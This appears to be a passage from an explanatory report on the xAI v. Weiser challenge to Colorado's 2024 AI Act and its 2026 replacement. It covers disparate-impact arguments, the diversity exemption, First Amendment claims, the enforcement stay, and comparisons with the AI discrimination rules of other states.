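In March 2026 Polis released a proposal to replace the act's bias audits and detailed mitigation plans with notices to the public. Legislators had not yet introduced a bill when xAI sued Weiser on 9 April. On 24 April the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) describes this as the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law under the December order.

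### Did the act require equal outcomes?

The Justice Department argued that the act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026), which collects the court documents, quotes the central passage of its complaint, which applies the critics' argument about disparate impact law to Colorado. Companies that face penalties will adjust their systems to remove gaps that no court has found unlawful, and "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance". (Here "calibration" means adjusting results by group, not the fairness metric.)

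To see how this pressure could work, suppose each success in the training programme is worth $10,000 and failures cost nothing. Equal selection rates would mean 150 fewer successes, a loss of $1.5 million. If a court counted each of the 800 rejections in group B as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be $16 million. A 10% risk of that penalty costs $1.6 million on average. The programme's managers might therefore choose equal selection even if they thought they had a 90% chance of winning.

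The opposing reading depends on the word "unlawful". If it refers to existing discrimination law, a gap counts as algorithmic discrimination only when that law forbids it, and the company can use the same justifications as before. If the scores predict success well and no less discriminatory alternative is available, the programme's gap would be lawful and would not need to be reported. The wording supports this reading, because "unlawful" comes before both "treatment" and "impact". The Justice Department (2026) left the word out when it announced its intervention, saying that the law required companies to prevent "unintentional disparate impact".

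The definition would also have ruled out the simplest way of balancing results, which is to set a lower cut-off for group B. It covered differential treatment of any individual, so the lower cut-off would normally have been algorithmic discrimination against applicants from group A. A company that responded to the act by lowering the cut-off would have replaced one legal risk with another, though it might still have tried a less visible method, such as using group data only in training.

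Other parts of the act support the federal argument. The act covers limited proficiency in English, which most discrimination laws do not protect as a separate trait. Including it would achieve little if "unlawful" referred only to existing law, so a careful company might have worried that the act made some new gaps unlawful. The duty to notify the attorney general is more troubling. A company that found a large gap would have had 90 days to decide whether it had "discovered" unlawful discrimination. Courts can take years to decide that question, so the company might have thought it safer to close the gap than to defend it.

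On balance, the act required companies to take care, not to produce equal outcomes, and it allowed justified gaps between groups. The Justice Department described how nervous companies might behave, not what the act required of them. The legal presumption would have reduced the pressure to equalise outcomes, since a company could qualify for it by assessing and documenting its systems. It is unknown how many companies would have equalised their results anyway, because none ever had to comply.

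### The exemption for increasing diversity

The act's definition of algorithmic discrimination excluded a company's use of a system solely to expand "an applicant, customer, or participant pool" in order to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination. In its complaint, xAI calls this exemption a form of discrimination that the state favours, and quotes the purposes but not the words about a pool.

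The omitted words matter because expanding an applicant pool is much milder than choosing between applicants by race. For example, the training programme could expand its pool by using software to advertise its course to more people in group B, without rejecting anyone from group A.

But "customer" and "participant" are broader than "applicant", so the training programme could argue that admitting more people from group B expands its pool of participants. The exemption would then cover a preference in selection itself, as the federal government feared. The narrower reading fits the word "pool" better, but the legislature defined neither "pool" nor "historical discrimination".

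Even on the broader reading, the exemption would have removed conduct only from the act's own definition of discrimination. The act left every other legal claim intact, so a rejected applicant from group A could still have sued under Title VII. The federal objection was that a state may not define discrimination and then excuse some of it because of its purpose, whether or not the applicant has another remedy. This challenge was more direct than the argument about pressure because it concerned the statute's wording rather than a prediction about companies.

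### Is a hiring score speech?

xAI also argued that the act violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Its product Grok is a large language model, which generates text in answer to users' requests. According to the complaint, people use Grok to screen résumés and process mortgage documents, so it would count as a high-risk system. xAI said the act would force it to change Grok's answers to promote Colorado's views, particularly on racial justice. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026) identifies three speech claims: that the act compelled speech, that it discriminated by content and viewpoint, and that it burdened the speech of Grok's users.

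These claims are weakest for the systems the act mainly addressed. When an employer rejects someone because of a score of 0.4, a discrimination law regulates the rejection, whatever the score expresses. The act's duty of care applied to discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans and similar matters, and did not cover essays about race.

The claims are stronger for a general-purpose model, because the same model may write a political essay for one user and rank job applicants for another. Retraining it to change the rankings may also change the essay. The act exempted developers from any obligation that adversely affected free speech, but xAI would have had to guess which obligations those were.

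The complaint also argued that the act regulated business outside Colorado, because it protected Colorado residents wherever a company developed or used its system. It further argued that terms such as "algorithmic discrimination" were unconstitutionally vague. A fixed metric and tolerance would have made the act clearer, but would also have made it look much more like a requirement of equal outcomes.

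### Who halted enforcement

Magistrate Judge Cyrus Y. Chung halted enforcement on 27 April 2026, but at the request of both sides. xAI, the Justice Department and Weiser had filed a joint motion, pointing out that legislators might soon amend or replace the act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). The order did not discuss whether the act was constitutional. Its terms, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reproduces in full, were these:

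- xAI must ask for a preliminary injunction, a temporary court order blocking the law, within 28 days after the state finally adopts rules to implement it.
- Weiser may not start an investigation or any other enforcement over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on that request.
- Both terms also apply to any replacement that legislators passed in the same session.
- All other deadlines in the case are on hold.

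As worded, the ban on enforcement protects every company, not only xAI. It also covers the replacement act, which is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. If Weiser adopted final rules on 15 December, for example, xAI would have until 12 January to file its request. Weiser could never enforce the act against violations that occurred before the court's ruling or in the two weeks after it. The order does not address what happens if xAI decides not to file, which is a real possibility now that the provisions it objected to are gone.

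As of 16 November 2026, the case was still open and no judge had ruled on any of the constitutional claims. The most recent docket entry was a lawyer's withdrawal on 2 October.

### What replaced it

Legislators passed a replacement on 12 May, and Polis signed it on 14 May. It had broad support from both parties, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies when the output of automated technology "materially influences" a decision, meaning that it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The main differences for companies that use such technology are these:

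| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Duty concerning discrimination | Reasonable care | No new duty |
| Testing | Impact assessments and annual reviews | None |
| Report to the attorney general | Within 90 days of discovering discrimination | None |
| Notice before the decision | Given directly where possible | A prominent public notice is enough |
| After an unfavourable decision | Main reasons for the decision | Description of the decision and the software's role, within 30 days |
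| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, if commercially reasonable |
| Diversity exemption | Yes | No |

The new act defines human review more strictly. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to change the decision, look at the relevant evidence, and not simply defer to the software. But a rejected applicant no longer has an explicit right to be told the main reasons for the decision.

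Existing discrimination law still applies. A person can sue the company that used the software, and sometimes the software's developer, under the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act, and a court must divide the blame between them. The developer is liable only if the company used the software as intended. Neither can use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to the other. Federal laws such as Title VII and the Fair Housing Act also apply, and complying with the new act is no defence under any of them. Colorado's separate 2021 statute still covers insurers.

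The new act does not cover advertising, so Colorado could not use it against a system that showed job ads mostly to men. The Dutch and French equality bodies found that Meta's system had done this.

### What notice and human review can achieve

The new rights help most when the software has used wrong information about a person. If the training programme recorded that an applicant had left school at 16 when she had in fact graduated, she could correct the record and ask for another decision. She would not need to belong to a protected group or prove discrimination.

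The rights do much less to address disparities between groups. A rejected applicant from group B learns about one decision but cannot compare the two groups' selection rates, which the act does not require the programme to calculate. Applicants also have no right under the act to correct predictions or scores. If the model learned from supervisors who failed to sign off a third of group B's successful trainees, the mistake is in other people's records, and the applicant's own data may be accurate.

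Human review can find some of the capable people whom a model rejects, but only among those who ask for it. Suppose that a tenth of the programme's rejected applicants request a review, and that they are typical of the rest. That is 20 people from A, of whom 2 would succeed, and 80 from B, of whom 8 would. If reviewers recognise half of those who would succeed and the programme finds extra places, it will admit one more capable person from A and four more from B. Group B's selection rate will rise only from 20% to 20.4%, so the gap between the groups will hardly change. Reviewers can also be biased, as Amsterdam found when it examined its caseworkers.

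Notices may be more useful indirectly. On request, a company must name the software, its version if any, and its developer, so people rejected by different employers could find out that the same product had scored them all. A lawyer could then investigate the product under existing discrimination law. This depends on enough people asking and on someone having records from which to calculate selection rates.

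Attorney General Weiser's rules will affect how well the act works. The law blog Byte Back (2026) reports that the August draft proposed detailed standards for material influence, disclosures and meaningful human review. Weiser's office published a revised draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. The US Chamber of Commerce objected that several provisions went further than the act, and asked for at least another year to comply (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The privacy organisation EPIC and two other advocacy groups asked for stronger rules. The act requires Weiser to adopt final rules by 1 January 2027. His office has said it will concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations".

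### What other states chose

Texas went further than Colorado in moving away from disparate impact. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026, prohibits developing or using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group, and specifies that disparate impact alone is not enough to prove intent. Under that act the training programme would not have to justify its cut-off, although an employer in Texas could still face a private claim under Title VII.

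Illinois still prohibits employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group in decisions such as hiring and promotion, under an amendment to its Human Rights Act that took effect in January 2026. The amendment does not name a metric or a threshold. It also bans using postal codes as a stand-in for a protected group. That ban could apply to a model that favours applicants from the east of a city because most of group B lives there, even if the employer aimed to narrow a gap.

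In December 2025, New Jersey's civil rights agency adopted rules that explain how disparate impact works under the state's Law Against Discrimination, including when the decision-maker relies on software. The rules follow broadly the same three steps as Title VII. New Jersey's general discrimination law therefore still applies roughly the standard that the word "unlawful" would have brought into Colorado's 2024 act.

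California's employment discrimination rules, in force since October 2025, apply existing law to automated systems and make an employer's testing for bias relevant when someone brings a claim. The state's privacy rules take effect on the same day as Colorado's new act. They cover only larger businesses and those that handle a lot of personal data, and only systems that make a significant decision without human involvement (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). These businesses must let people opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a human who can overturn it.

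California makes an exception for systems that a business uses only to judge a person's ability to perform in a job or course, if the system works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. To rely on the exception, the training programme would have to show that its scores predict success and that its 60-point gap is lawful. An employer in California that wants to avoid offering an appeal therefore has to show that its system does not unlawfully discriminate, a question that Colorado's new act leaves to the courts.
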